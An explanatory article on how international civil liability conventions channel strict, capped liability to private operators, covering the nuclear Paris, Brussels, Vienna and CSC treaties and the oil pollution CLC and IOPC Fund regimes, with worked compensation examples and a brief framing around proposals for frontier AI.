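# Channeling liability to private operators through international conventions, from nuclear power and oil tankers to frontier AI

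## What a liability convention does and where the model came from

A civil liability convention is a treaty in which states agree to enact the same rules about who pays for a certain kind of accident. The best-known ones cover nuclear power plants and oil tankers. They make one private party liable for the damage, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed sum that it must insure in advance. In most cases, further money is available beyond that sum. Lawyers and policy researchers have since proposed the same design for other hazards, most recently for catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

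These treaties deal with accidents in one country that injure people in another. The firm that caused the accident may not own enough to pay the victims. Several firms may have contributed (the designer, the builder, the maker of a faulty valve, the company running the plant), and a victim across the border has little chance of finding out which is legally at fault, let alone proving it. It may also be unclear where to sue. The victim's own courts may refuse the case, the courts of the other country may apply an unfamiliar law, and a judgment won at home is worth little if the defendant keeps its assets abroad and nobody there will enforce it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the first nuclear treaty, gives similar reasons why many states thought general tort law (the ordinary law of compensation for wrongs) unsuited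 to reactors. It adds a reason specific to radiation, that injuries may not appear for many years.

### Suing the state or suing the firm

International law also allows the victims' government to take up their claim and demand reparation from the government of the country where the accident happened. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a legal study of environmental harm, finds this route narrow because a state owes its neighbours only reasonable care in supervising dangerous activities. If its inspectors did their job and the plant failed anyway, the state has broken no duty and the victims have no claim against it.

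A treaty can close the gap by making the state itself liable without fault, as the 1972 Space Liability Convention does. Under Article II, reproduced in JAXA's *Convention on International Liability for Damage*, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. "Launching state" includes a state that procures a launch and one whose territory or facility someone else uses for a launch, so a government can have to pay for damage caused by a private company's rocket. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)* records only one use of the treaty. In 1978 Canada claimed against the Soviet Union after Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered satellite, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

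Governments have not wanted to extend this to ordinary industry. For decades, United Nations work on the subject considered how far states should become the insurers of risky activities on their territory, and *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* reports that states "have shown no appetite" for the role. Under a civil liability convention, each member state instead passes a statute and opens its courts to victims, who can then sue a private party without needing any government to take up the case.

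Some lawyers regard this as a retreat. Caroline Foster, whom the same study quotes, argues that a general scheme of operator liability accepts the "abdication" of states from a core public function, protecting people from physical harm. The study argues that states keep their duty of care alongside the treaty. This is formally correct for nuclear accidents, since the Nuclear Energy Agency writes that the operator's exclusive liability is not meant to affect the responsibility of states towards each other. But the study also acknowledges that the state's failures of oversight may escape scrutiny when every claim goes to a private firm, which supports a good part of Foster's argument.

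### The standard elements

The nuclear and oil treaties share a set of rules. The first is strict liability, which means that claimants must prove the accident caused their loss but not that anyone was at fault. In a reactor accident, proving negligence would depend on technical evidence that outsiders can hardly obtain.

Channeling directs all claims for an accident to one predetermined party. The treaties on nuclear power call this party the operator, normally the holder of the plant's licence; in the oil regime it is the registered shipowner. Under legal channeling only the operator can be liable, so a claim against the maker of a faulty valve fails. Under economic channeling the valve maker can be held liable, but the operator's insurance or indemnity pays. Legal channeling usually also removes most of the operator's recourse, its right to recover what it paid from someone else, such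 as a supplier. The Nuclear Energy Agency reasons that if recourse survived, every supplier would have to buy insurance against a risk that the operator's policy already covers, and victims would be no better off.

The next rules concern money. A cap is the most an operator must pay for one accident, though some states set no cap for their nuclear operators and limit only the insurance they must hold. Financial security is the insurance or other guarantee that the operator must hold to cover its liability. The two belong together because insurers do not write unlimited policies, and because without insurance a victim can win a judgment against a company that has no money to pay it. A further fund may pay once the operator's share has run out. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the fund for tanker spills, while the nuclear treaties rely more on governments.

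The last two rules are procedural. The first sends all claims from an accident to a single court, usually in the country where it happened, and requires the other member states to enforce the judgment without reopening the merits. Otherwise, courts in several countries could together award more than the cap, and none of them could divide a limited sum fairly among all the victims. The second sets a time limit, after which claims lapse. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes this limit as a compromise, because radiation injuries can emerge late but insurers do not want to hold reserves for decades against claims of unknown size.

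### What each side gives up

In the preamble to the Paris Convention, published in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989), the governments say they want "adequate and equitable compensation" for victims while making sure that the development of peaceful nuclear energy "is not thereby hindered".

Civil liability treaties promise only "adequate" compensation. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that develops international law, has explained in its principles on the subject that compensation can be adequate even if it is less than full, so long as it is neither arbitrary nor grossly disproportionate to the damage. The Space Liability Convention, by contrast, aims for a "full and equitable measure of compensation", according to the summary in ECOLEX's *Convention on International Liability for Damage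 Caused by Space Objects*. Victims under civil liability treaties therefore give up whatever part of their loss exceeds the available money. Under legal channeling they also lose the right to sue a careless supplier, and many of them must go to a foreign court. In return, they know in advance whom to sue, they don't have to argue about fault, and there is money available to compensate them.

The operator gives up its best defence, that it took all reasonable care, and pays for its suppliers' mistakes as well as its own. In return, its liability is limited to a predictable amount. Without such limits, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the nuclear industry faced an "uncertain and potentially ruinous liability burden". States surrender some control over their own law and courts, and in the nuclear treaties they also back the operator with public money, but they gain an industry and avoid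 being held liable themselves. Suppliers benefit most, since they give up almost nothing and receive something close to immunity. Knowing who wanted the rules helps explain why.

### Reactors: the risk nobody would take

Until 1954 the United States government owned every American reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run them, and the companies soon raised the question of liability. Green (1973), a former Atomic Energy Commission lawyer who had worked on the bill, recalls in *Nuclear Power* an understanding, "tacit at least", to keep liability out of the debate over the bill because public alarm might sink it.

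American insurers offered between $50 million and $65 million of cover per nuclear plant, four times more than any single industrial plant had ever been able to buy, but a serious accident could cost far more. In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Experts did not find the combination of circumstances behind those figures credible, as Green points out, but even the industry's own witnesses could imagine claims well above $500 million. An executive of Westinghouse, which built reactors, told Congress that the company could not risk its financial stability for a relatively small project. General Electric, the other main supplier, said it would leave the business unless Congress acted.

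Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Each large plant had to carry all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million, and the government would indemnify the next $500 million. No one was liable for damage beyond that $560 million, which was about 8 per cent of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate for property damage alone. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson, 1990) traces the $500 million figure to James Ramey, a congressional staff director, who split the difference between companies that wanted unlimited indemnity and members of Congress who wanted none. Nobody had calculated it from expected damage.

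The cover protected whoever was liable, an arrangement known as economic channeling. It applied to the utility, the designer and the parts supplier, and would have applied to an airline whose badly maintained plane crashed into a reactor. The scheme did not impose strict liability. State law still decided whether anyone was liable, so victims would have received nothing if a court found no fault. That omission fits the scheme's original purpose. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission testified that it had "not approached this from the standpoint of disaster insurance" for the public and was trying to remove a roadblock for industry. Members of the congressional committee pressed for more attention to victims, but Green concludes that removing the roadblock remained the main concern. Congress has since rebuilt the scheme, and reactor owners now fund the layer that taxpayers once guaranteed.

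The American statute did not protect American companies that sold reactors to Europe. According to Abraham, in *Nuclear Liability*, suppliers wanted the European market but would not accept claims for accidents outside the United States. In 1959 a report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, argued that liability should pass completely to the operator once a supplier has delivered its goods, because the supplier no longer controls them. The report also noted that victims might otherwise sue the suppliers, who had more money. Abraham credits the report with turning economic channeling into legal channeling. That may be too generous, since a draft European convention already barred suits against suppliers in 1958.

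Insurers were pushing in the same direction. *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* (Kyrtsis and Rentetzi, 2021) describes the nuclear insurance pools, groups of companies that each took a share of a risk too large for any one of them. The pools reinsured each other across borders, so they needed compatible laws in the countries involved. William Belser, who led the European insurers' committee on atomic risks, warned that legal channeling in one country could never work fully while its neighbours lacked it, because a supplier protected at home could still lose a lawsuit in a neighbouring country. This is the practical argument for adopting a treaty instead of relying on good national statutes.

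The insurers did not get everything they asked for. They wanted to provide the full cover once per installation, so that after an accident they could decide whether to renew. Governments wanted the full cover to be available again for each new accident. The Paris Convention now requires financial security for every accident but allows policies written per installation. If a first accident uses up the policy and no insurer will replace it, the state must provide the money up to the required amount. Kyrtsis and Rentetzi rely heavily on the insurers' archives, so their account may overstate the insurers' role, and they note that insurers sat in the formal negotiations as observers at best. Still, the result is close to what the pools had argued for. Western European states signed the Paris Convention in July 1960, and the Vienna Convention, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sponsored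 for a worldwide membership, followed in 1963.

### Tankers: the Torrey Canyon

The liability regime for oil tankers used the same design but, unlike the nuclear one, followed a disaster. On 18 March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon, bound from Kuwait to Wales, ran onto a rock between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017) calls it the world's first major oil tanker disaster. The ship carried 119,328 tons of crude, according to Bonsal, a judge in later American litigation over the wreck, and the oil reached beaches on both sides of the English Channel.

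Ten days later, the New Zealand Press Association's *Whom To Sue?* reported The Times's view that the victims would probably recover very little. A leading maritime lawyer put the owners' liability below £1.5 million, perhaps just enough to pay for the detergent. The ship flew the Liberian flag and carried a cargo for British Petroleum. Its owner, the Barracuda Tanker Corporation, was a Bermudian company according to Rares, a judge, but a Liberian one controlled by Wall Street according to Time's *Insurance in the Wake of the Torrey Canyon*. Victims such as Cornish hoteliers had little hope of establishing where it was based.

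Britain was lucky to be paid. *Pollution at Sea*, a book on maritime law, explains that the Torrey Canyon's owner was beyond the reach of the English courts but had two other tankers. Four months after the wreck, one of them, the Lake Palourde, put in at Singapore, where the British government had it arrested. The owner and its insurers then agreed to answer the claim in England. Britain and France had sought $22 million but settled for $7.2 million, which a news report in the Congressional Record noted was exactly the bond the owner had posted to free the ship. Most tankers at the time belonged to companies with a single ship, and if the Torrey Canyon's owner had been one of them, Britain would have had no other ship to arrest.

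The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, set up a legal committee to address the questions raised by the wreck. The resulting treaty was adopted on 29 November 1969 and took effect in June 1975, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*. It made the shipowner strictly liable, up to a cap that did not apply if the owner was actually at fault. Its rules were much like those of the nuclear treaties, although those had been written to settle in advance how much an industry could lose, and this one responded to governments that had already paid for a clean-up and struggled to recover the cost.

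### The decisions a drafter faces

Anyone who wants a treaty of this kind for a new hazard has to settle the following questions, roughly in this order, because each answer limits the options for the next.

1. Who is liable? The drafter needs a party that a stranger abroad can identify and an insurer will cover, and must decide whether suppliers keep any exposure of their own.
2. For what damage? Injury and broken property are the easy part. Lost income, harm to the environment and the cost of precautions are harder, and so are the proof of causation and the date after which claims lapse.
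3. Up to what sum? A low cap is easy to insure and leaves victims short. A high one may exceed anything that insurers will sell.
4. Who pays the rest? The candidates are the rest of the industry, its customers, the state where the accident happened, or all the member states together. If none of them pays, the victims do.
5. Which states must join? A supplier's immunity ends at the border of a country that stays out, and a victim who lives there may have no claim under the treaty at all.

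## How the nuclear conventions pay for an accident

In much of western Europe, the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 adds public money to the compensation available under the Paris Convention. Their members revised both in 2004, and the revised Paris text took effect on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). Elsewhere the main texts are the Vienna Convention, in a 1963 and a 1997 version, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC), which governments adopted in 1997 to add international funds to the compensation available under either the Paris or the Vienna system.

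Suppose a reactor in a state that has joined the Brussels Supplementary Convention releases radioactive material, and the wind carries it into a neighbouring member state. A dairy farmer there has to destroy her herd, and twenty years later she develops cancer. The articles that would govern her claim are in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005).

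### Whom she sues and what she must prove

A claimant sues the plant's operator, which Article 1(a)(vi) of the Paris Convention defines as the person whom the public authority has designated or recognised as the operator of that plant. Under Article 3(a), she must prove that a nuclear incident at the plant, or one involving nuclear substances from it, caused the damage. If a fire and radiation together ruined her barn, and the damage from each cannot reasonably be separated, Article 3(b) treats the whole loss as nuclear damage.

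A claimant can easily prove damage to her herd, but it is harder to prove that the accident caused her cancer. Article 14(b) leaves whatever the treaty does not regulate to national law, including the standard of proof for causation. Šoljan (1998), in *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, points out that complete proof may be practically impossible after low doses. The same illness has other causes, and decades later it can be hard to show that a particular person received any radiation. Under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove fault, but she still has to prove causation.

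Under Article 6, a victim can sue only the operator or, where national law allows it, the operator's insurer directly, with two narrow exceptions. First, transport treaties that already existed in July 1960 still apply, so a carrier may have to pay, though it then takes over the victim's claim against the operator. Second, Germany, Austria and Greece reserved the right to keep other parties liable so long as the operator's insurance or the state fully covers their liability, which amounts to economic channeling in a treaty otherwise based on legal channeling.

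For accidents in transit, Article 4 makes the sending operator liable until another operator takes over liability, by written contract or by taking charge of the material. The new operator must have a direct economic interest in the cargo. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Liability and Transport* (2023) explains that without this condition, an operator from a state with a low liability amount could assume liability for other companies' shipments just to save them insurance premiums.

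### Defences and recourse

The operator has very few defences. Under Article 9, the operator is not liable if the accident was directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Under Article 6(e), a court may also reduce a claimant's award if her own gross negligence or deliberate act contributed to her loss and national law permits the reduction.

Operators are liable under the revised Paris Convention even if an earthquake causes the accident. The 1963 Vienna Convention excused them for accidents caused by a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" unless the law of the state where the plant stood provided otherwise. The 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention dropped this exception because, according to Šoljan, engineers could by then build plants to withstand earthquakes. But the CSC, adopted at the same conference on the same day, keeps the exception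 in its annex, which sets the liability rules for CSC members that belong to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention.

Once the operator has paid, Article 6(f) allows it to recover the money only from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage or where a contract expressly provides for recourse. A supplier whose careless work caused the accident therefore owes the operator nothing unless it agreed in advance to pay. The Vienna Convention has the same two grounds, and the CSC annex does not allow national law to add others.

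Under Article 5 of the Brussels Convention, states that contributed public money share any right of recourse the operator has. Article IX.2 of the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC; Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2025) goes further by allowing the state where the plant stands to recover public funds from the operator if the operator was at fault. This is one of the few provisions in these treaties under which an operator can pay more for an accident because it was careless.

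### Which losses count

Article 1(a)(vii) of the revised Paris Convention covers death and personal injury, and loss of or damage to property, in every member state. It then adds four kinds of loss that count only "to the extent determined by the law of the competent court":

- financial loss that follows from the injury or the property damage;
- the cost of restoring a damaged environment, unless the damage is insignificant;
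- income lost by people with a direct economic interest in using the environment, if the damage to it is significant;
- the cost of preventive measures, and any further damage those measures cause.

A farmer's herd is property, and her lost milk sales result from the damage to it. A fisherman doesn't own the sea, so he would have to rely on the rule about lost income from the environment. Article 3(a) excludes damage to the plant itself, and to property on the site used in connection with it, from the operator's liability, so the cost of the wrecked reactor doesn't reduce the money available for the neighbours' claims.

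The 1963 Vienna Convention defined nuclear damage much more narrowly than the later texts do. It named only death, injury and property damage, and left other losses to the law of the court hearing the case. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered environmental harm. According to Šoljan, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl persuaded negotiators that prevention, environmental damage and economic loss could make up most of an accident's cost. There was a real objection to widening the definition, because money spent on restoring a forest leaves less for the injured. The 1997 Vienna text and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) nevertheless went slightly further than the Paris revision later did. They cover any other economic loss that the court's general law allows, provided it does not arise from environmental damage. They also require only an "economic interest"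 in the environment, while the Paris revision requires a direct one.

Insurers were most worried about claims for preventive measures. The European Insurance Committee warned of speculative claims from people who took "any manner of action (including going to holiday)" and then called it reasonable. It wanted cover only for measures that the authorities had ordered. The treaties instead let anyone take preventive measures, but these must be appropriate and proportionate, and a state may require official approval. Measures can also be taken before any radiation escapes if there is a grave and imminent threat, so an evacuation can count even if no release follows.

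### One court and two deadlines

Under Article 13, the farmer must sue in a single court in the state where the accident happened. Article 14 forbids the court to treat her worse because of her nationality or where she lives. Her own government may bring the claim for her if she consents. A state that owes money under the treaty cannot claim immunity from the suit. Other Paris members must enforce the judgment, whereas Article XIII of the CSC allows a state to refuse recognition on grounds of fraud, lack of a fair hearing or public policy.

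The disadvantage of this arrangement for her is that a foreign court decides what her losses are worth. Compensation for the four optional kinds of loss depends on that court's law, so she may receive nothing for a loss that her own courts would compensate.

Article 8 of the revised Paris Convention gives victims 30 years from the accident to sue for personal injury and 10 years for everything else. National law may also require them to sue within a set period, never shorter than three years, after they knew or should have known of both the damage and the operator liable. A victim who develops cancer can therefore still sue in year 20 if she meets any such national deadline. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, her claim would have lapsed after 10 years. The 1997 Vienna text has the same limits as revised Paris, but the annex to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) keeps the 10-year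 limit even for injuries, unless insurance or state funds cover the operator for longer.

Victims who claim in time may still find that earlier claimants have used up the fund. The 1997 Vienna Convention gives death and injury claims priority when money runs short, but Šoljan notes that this does not keep money available for victims who fall ill many years later. During the negotiations, Poland proposed unlimited liability for death and injury claims, with a share of the operator's money reserved for them and the state paying once that ran out, but the conference did not adopt the proposal.

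### The three layers

Article 7(a) of the Paris Convention requires each member state to make its operators liable for at least €700 million per accident. Under Article 10(a), the operator must hold insurance or other security for the amount its state has set. The insurer must give the public authority two months' notice before cancelling, and it cannot cancel cover for a shipment while the material is in transit. If the insurance falls short, Article 10(c) requires the state to pay the difference, up to at least €700 million. Interest and legal costs are payable in addition to these amounts.

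A state may set a lower liability amount for an installation that poses less danger, but not below €70 million. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of a small research reactor with liability of €70 million. If an accident there causes more damage than that, the state must pay the rest up to at least €700 million. The lower amount doesn't reduce victims' compensation, and it spares the operator from buying insurance out of proportion to its risk, but it leaves taxpayers covering most of the first layer of compensation.

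The Brussels Convention adds two layers of compensation under Article 3(b). The state where the plant stands covers damage between €700 million and €1.2 billion, and all the member states jointly cover damage from there to €1.5 billion. If a state raises its operators' liability to €1 billion, its layer shrinks from €500 million to €200 million. The total stays the same, so the higher liability protects the state's treasury more than the victims. The member states still owe their joint €300 million even if the operator has money left or its liability has no limit.

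Article 12 divides 35 per cent of the joint layer among the members according to their shares of combined gross domestic product (GDP), and the other 65 per cent according to their shares of combined reactor capacity, measured as thermal power. A country with 20 per cent of the GDP and half the reactor capacity would owe 39.5 per cent of the layer, or €118.5 million. A country with 5 per cent of the GDP and no reactors would owe €5.25 million.

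Not all victims can claim on every layer. Article 2 of the Paris Convention lets victims in some non-member states, including any state without a nuclear installation, claim on the first €700 million. The other two layers, which come from the Brussels Convention, are essentially for damage in its member states, with some cover at sea. If the farmer had lived in a non-nuclear country outside both treaties, she would have shared in the first layer but had no claim on the other two.

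### The Vienna rules and the CSC

The Vienna Convention has no equivalent of the Brussels layers. Its 1963 version required only US$5 million from the operator, at the dollar's gold value that year. The 1997 version raised the minimum to 300 million SDR (Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). A state may require as little as 150 million SDR from the operator if it guarantees the rest with public funds. Bulgaria's delegate had suggested 15 million SDR, arguing that large liability funds could hold back safety improvements in countries short of money. A transitional clause allowed states to use a lower minimum of 100 million SDR for up to 15 years.

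| Treaty | Operator or its state | All member states jointly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Paris and Brussels | €1.2 billion | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| Vienna 1963 | US$5 million (1963 gold value) | none | US$5 million |
| Vienna 1997 | 300 million SDR | none | 300 million SDR |
| CSC | 300 million SDR | about 300 million SDR if most nuclear states join | about 600 million SDR |

The joint layer of the CSC has no fixed size. Under Article IV, each member's contribution has two parts:

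contribution = (300 SDR × its reactor capacity) + (its share of UN assessments × 10% of the capacity payments of all members)

Capacity is measured in megawatts of thermal power, and the share of UN assessments is the member's portion of what all CSC members owe to the United Nations budget. About 91 per cent of the money is therefore assessed on reactor capacity. States with no reactors that pay the lowest UN rate contribute nothing. Except for the state where the accident happened, no member pays a larger percentage of the total than its UN rate plus eight percentage points. This margin grows as the members' combined capacity grows.

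The treaty needed members with a combined 400,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity to take effect, and at that size the formula yields 132 million SDR before the ceiling. Reaching 300 million SDR would take about 909,000 megawatts. *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's commentary on both 1997 treaties, records that the committee's chairman first proposed 350 SDR per megawatt to reach 300 million with a realistic number of early members. He lowered the rate after several delegations found it too high. Members pay only after an accident, when the state whose courts have jurisdiction calls for the money.

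An early draft would have funded the extra layer through a levy on every nuclear operator in the member states. Opponents argued that safety standards differed widely and that operators held to strict standards should not pay for accidents at unsafe plants elsewhere. Others worried that operators would take less care if governments paid for everything above the first layer. Šoljan reports that several years of talks produced no agreement on an industry contribution, so governments fund the entire extra layer.

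The United States was another difficulty because its law channels liability economically, while the treaties channel it legally. The CSC annex therefore accepts a national law already in place on 1 January 1995, provided that it imposes strict liability for substantial damage outside the plant, indemnifies anyone else who is liable, and makes at least 1 billion SDR available for a civil nuclear power plant. Šoljan thinks this owed more to "political realities" than to legal coherence. That seems right, but a worldwide fund based on reactor capacity would have been much weaker without the United States, which had the most capacity.

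Article XI of the CSC makes half of the joint layer available for damage anywhere in the member states and reserves the other half for damage outside the state where the plant stands. The United States first proposed a fund for foreign victims only. Some nuclear states objected that this broke the rule against discrimination, and others answered that the rule applied to civil liability and need not extend to extra public money. The argument for reserving a share is that most damage usually falls near the plant, so the whole contribution of a country with no reactors could otherwise go to another country's domestic losses. A state can remove the split by guaranteeing, before any accident, 600 million SDR of its own to be paid without discrimination.

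### Two billion euros of damage

Suppose an accident causes €2 billion of damage, all of it in member states, and every layer of funding is at its treaty minimum. The Paris and Brussels conventions supply €1.5 billion. If the court divides this equally, each claimant receives 75 per cent of their loss, so a farmer who lost a herd worth €100,000 receives €75,000. Under Article 8 of the Brussels Convention, a state may instead set fair criteria for dividing the money when damage is likely to exceed €1.5 billion. It could put the injured first, but it could not favour its own citizens. If the state's law does not cap the operator's liability, claimants can also pursue the operator's remaining assets for the unpaid 25 per cent.

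Under the 1997 Vienna minimum alone, 300 million SDR would be available for the same accident, an amount the IAEA put at about €370 million in May 2020. Split in proportion to losses, it would cover 18.5 per cent of each claim, or €18,500 for the herd. But that treaty gives priority to claims for death and injury. If these account for €200 million of the damage, those victims recover in full, and the remaining €170 million covers about 9 per cent of all other claims. The farmer would then receive roughly €9,400.

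A CSC fund of another 300 million SDR would bring the total to €740 million. This example ignores the priority for injuries and assumes that €1.6 billion of the damage is in the country with the reactor and €400 million is abroad. The first layer and the unreserved half of the fund pay all victims 27.75 per cent of their losses. The other half, €185 million, is reserved for victims abroad and raises their recovery to 74 per cent. The farmer abroad receives €74,000, almost as much as under Paris and Brussels, while a farmer with the same loss in the reactor's country receives €27,750.

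## How the oil pollution conventions pay for a spill

Like the Paris and Brussels system, the oil treaties have three layers of compensation, but governments pay almost none of it. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the shipowner and its insurer pay first. The 1992 Fund Convention adds a second layer, and a 2003 protocol adds an optional third, the Supplementary Fund. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for both. All three texts are in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the London-based intergovernmental organisation that runs the upper two layers.

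Suppose a tanker of 50,000 tons runs aground and its crude oil reaches a fishing coast, causing 400 million SDR of damage.

### Who is liable and who is protected

Article III of the Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for pollution damage. The damage must occur in a member state or its waters, up to 200 nautical miles out, but the ship can fly any flag. Claims can cover clean-up costs and income lost because of the contamination. For harm to the environment itself, the treaty limits compensation to lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration.

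Victims sue in the state where the damage occurred, so a fisherman can sue at home, whereas the dairy farmer in the nuclear example had to sue in the reactor's country. The fisherman has less time than the farmer did. He must sue within three years of the damage and no more than six years after the spill.

The owner is not liable if it proves that the spill was caused by war, by an exceptional and irresistible natural event, solely by a third party's deliberate act, or by a government's failure to maintain navigational aids. The 1992 Fund still pays in most of these cases. If a tsunami wrecks a tanker, for example, the owner owes nothing and the Fund pays up to its usual limit. The Fund does not pay if war caused the spill, or if the claimant cannot prove that the oil came from a ship.

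Article III(4) protects people other than the shipowner from claims for pollution damage. It covers the crew and the owner's employees and agents, pilots and others who perform services for the ship, and its charterers, managers and operators. It also covers authorised salvors and anyone taking preventive measures. They lose this protection only if they meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result.

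This protection is narrower than the immunity of nuclear suppliers. The list omits shipbuilders and the owner of another vessel in a collision, and the Erika and Prestige spills led to long disputes over who else victims could sue. Oddly, a company that charters a whole tanker and runs it day to day is protected, while the registered owner is liable even if it owns only one ship and has no staff. The main advantage of making the registered owner liable is that anyone can find its name in a register.

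Article III(5) also preserves the owner's right to recover compensation from third parties, which the nuclear treaties mostly remove. The Fund has similar rights. After the tanker Marine Honour and the dredger Vox Maxima collided in Singapore in June 2024, the Fund paid victims of the spill. It plans to claim against the money that the dredger's owner and insurer set aside for their own liability, according to the record of the Funds' November meetings (IOPC Funds, 2025).

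### The shipowner's cap

The cap depends on the ship's gross tonnage, which measures its internal volume and not the weight of its cargo. Article V sets it at 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons and adds 631 SDR for each further ton. The maximum is 89.77 million SDR, which a ship reaches at about 140,000 tons. For the 50,000-ton tanker:

4,510,000 + (45,000 × 631) = 32,905,000 SDR

That is about US$44 million at the exchange rate in an April 2025 note by the IOPC Funds (2025).

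The shipowner's liability cap depends on the ship's tonnage, which is easy to check but predicts damage poorly. The Princess Empress, which spilled oil off the Philippines in February 2023, measured 508 tons, so its owner's cap was 4.51 million SDR. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid £25.4 million for the spill, more than five times that cap, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A voluntary agreement called STOPIA partly corrects for this by having owners of participating small tankers reimburse the Fund for compensation up to 20 million SDR.

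An owner loses the cap only if claimants prove that the damage resulted from its personal act or omission, and that it either intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that such damage would probably result. Negligence by the owner or recklessness by the crew is not enough. Under the 1969 convention, the owner's actual fault was enough.

To use the cap, the owner or its insurer must deposit the capped sum with a court or provide a guarantee for it. Claimants then cannot pursue the owner's other assets, and courts must release any ship they have arrested over the spill. Britain could still arrest a sister ship today, as it did after the Torrey Canyon spill, but it would have to release the ship once the owner had deposited or guaranteed that sum.

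Governments can raise the caps without negotiating a new treaty. If two-thirds of the member states voting in the IMO's legal committee approve an increase, it takes effect unless a quarter of the members object within 18 months. A member can then avoid the increase only by leaving the treaty. Governments used this procedure to raise the caps by about 50 per cent from November 2003. They have not raised the caps since, so inflation has eroded their value.

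### The insurance certificate

A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or another guarantee up to its liability cap. The state where the ship is registered checks the cover and issues a certificate, which the ship must carry. Any member state can issue one for a ship registered in a non-member state. An insurer that wants to end the cover early must normally give the authorities three months' notice.

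Under Article VII(11), member states must also ensure that any tanker above this threshold, wherever it is registered, is insured when it enters or leaves their ports. An owner whose country has not joined the treaty therefore still needs insurance to trade with countries that have.

Victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can rely on the cap even if the owner has lost the right to it, and can refuse to pay if the owner caused the pollution by wilful misconduct. But it cannot refuse to pay because the owner is bankrupt, or use other defences it would have against the owner, such as unpaid premiums.

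### How oil receivers pay for the rest

The 1992 Fund pays when the damage exceeds the owner's cap, when the owner has a defence, or when neither the owner nor its insurer can pay. Total compensation for one spill can reach 203 million SDR, including anything the owner and its insurer have paid. The limit would rise to 300.74 million SDR if three member states together received at least 600 million tons of oil in a year. India, Japan and South Korea, the three largest receivers, received a combined total of about 528 million tons in 2024.

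Any company that receives more than 150,000 tons of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute to the Fund. The Fund divides the money it needs by the total tonnage received in its member states, and each company pays that rate on its own tonnage. For a large spill, the Fund uses the tonnage each company received in the year before the accident, so a company cannot reduce its bill by receiving less oil afterwards.

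In the preamble to the Fund Convention, governments state that the shipping industry and oil cargo interests should share the cost of a spill. They have since taken the same approach in a convention on hazardous cargo, which takes effect in November 2027, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Hazardous cargo compensation regime enters into force in 2027*.

A Japanese refinery could object to paying for a spill from a badly maintained tanker in the Philippines, and a similar objection helped defeat the proposed levy on nuclear operators. But the cost of a spill is small when spread over more than 1.4 billion tons of oil a year, and oil deliveries are easy to measure.

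Governments must report which companies received oil and make them pay their contributions, but do not owe the contributions themselves unless they volunteer to. In 2024, 38 member states received no contributing oil, so nobody there owed a levy on that year's receipts, yet their coasts were fully covered. This coverage makes membership very attractive to a small coastal state.

The weak point is reporting. At the end of 2025, 29 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back to 1999. The Fund can now bill companies using estimates of the oil they received. It also defers payment of a government's own claims if that government's reports or its companies' contributions are at least two years overdue. This applied to 16 states, including Russia, though private victims in those states can still be paid. Despite the reporting gaps, companies had paid 99.58 per cent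 of all contributions that the 1992 Fund had ever levied.

The Supplementary Fund raises the total to 750 million SDR for damage in the states that have joined it. It collects money in the same way, but it treats every member state as receiving at least 1 million tons of oil, and the government pays for any part of that amount that no company covers. If a state has not reported its oil receipts, victims there get nothing from the fund until it does. They lose the money permanently if the state fails to report within a year of a warning.

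### A spill costing 400 million SDR

How much of the 400 million SDR victims recover depends on which treaties their country has joined.

| Million SDR | Civil Liability Convention only | With the 1992 Fund | With the Supplementary Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| 1992 Fund | 0 | 170.1 | 170.1 |
| Supplementary Fund | 0 | 0 | 197.0 |
| Unpaid | 367.1 | 197.0 | 0 |
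| Share of each claim paid | 8.2% | 50.75% | 100% |

Indonesia falls in the first column. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, 1992* lists it as a party, but it is only an observer at the 1992 Fund. A fisherman there who lost $10,000 would receive about $820 under the treaties. He would receive $5,075 in a country that belongs to the 1992 Fund, and the full amount in one that has also joined the Supplementary Fund.

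The Supplementary Fund also speeds up payment. Without it, the 1992 Fund may at first have to pay only part of each claim, in case the total exceeds its limit.

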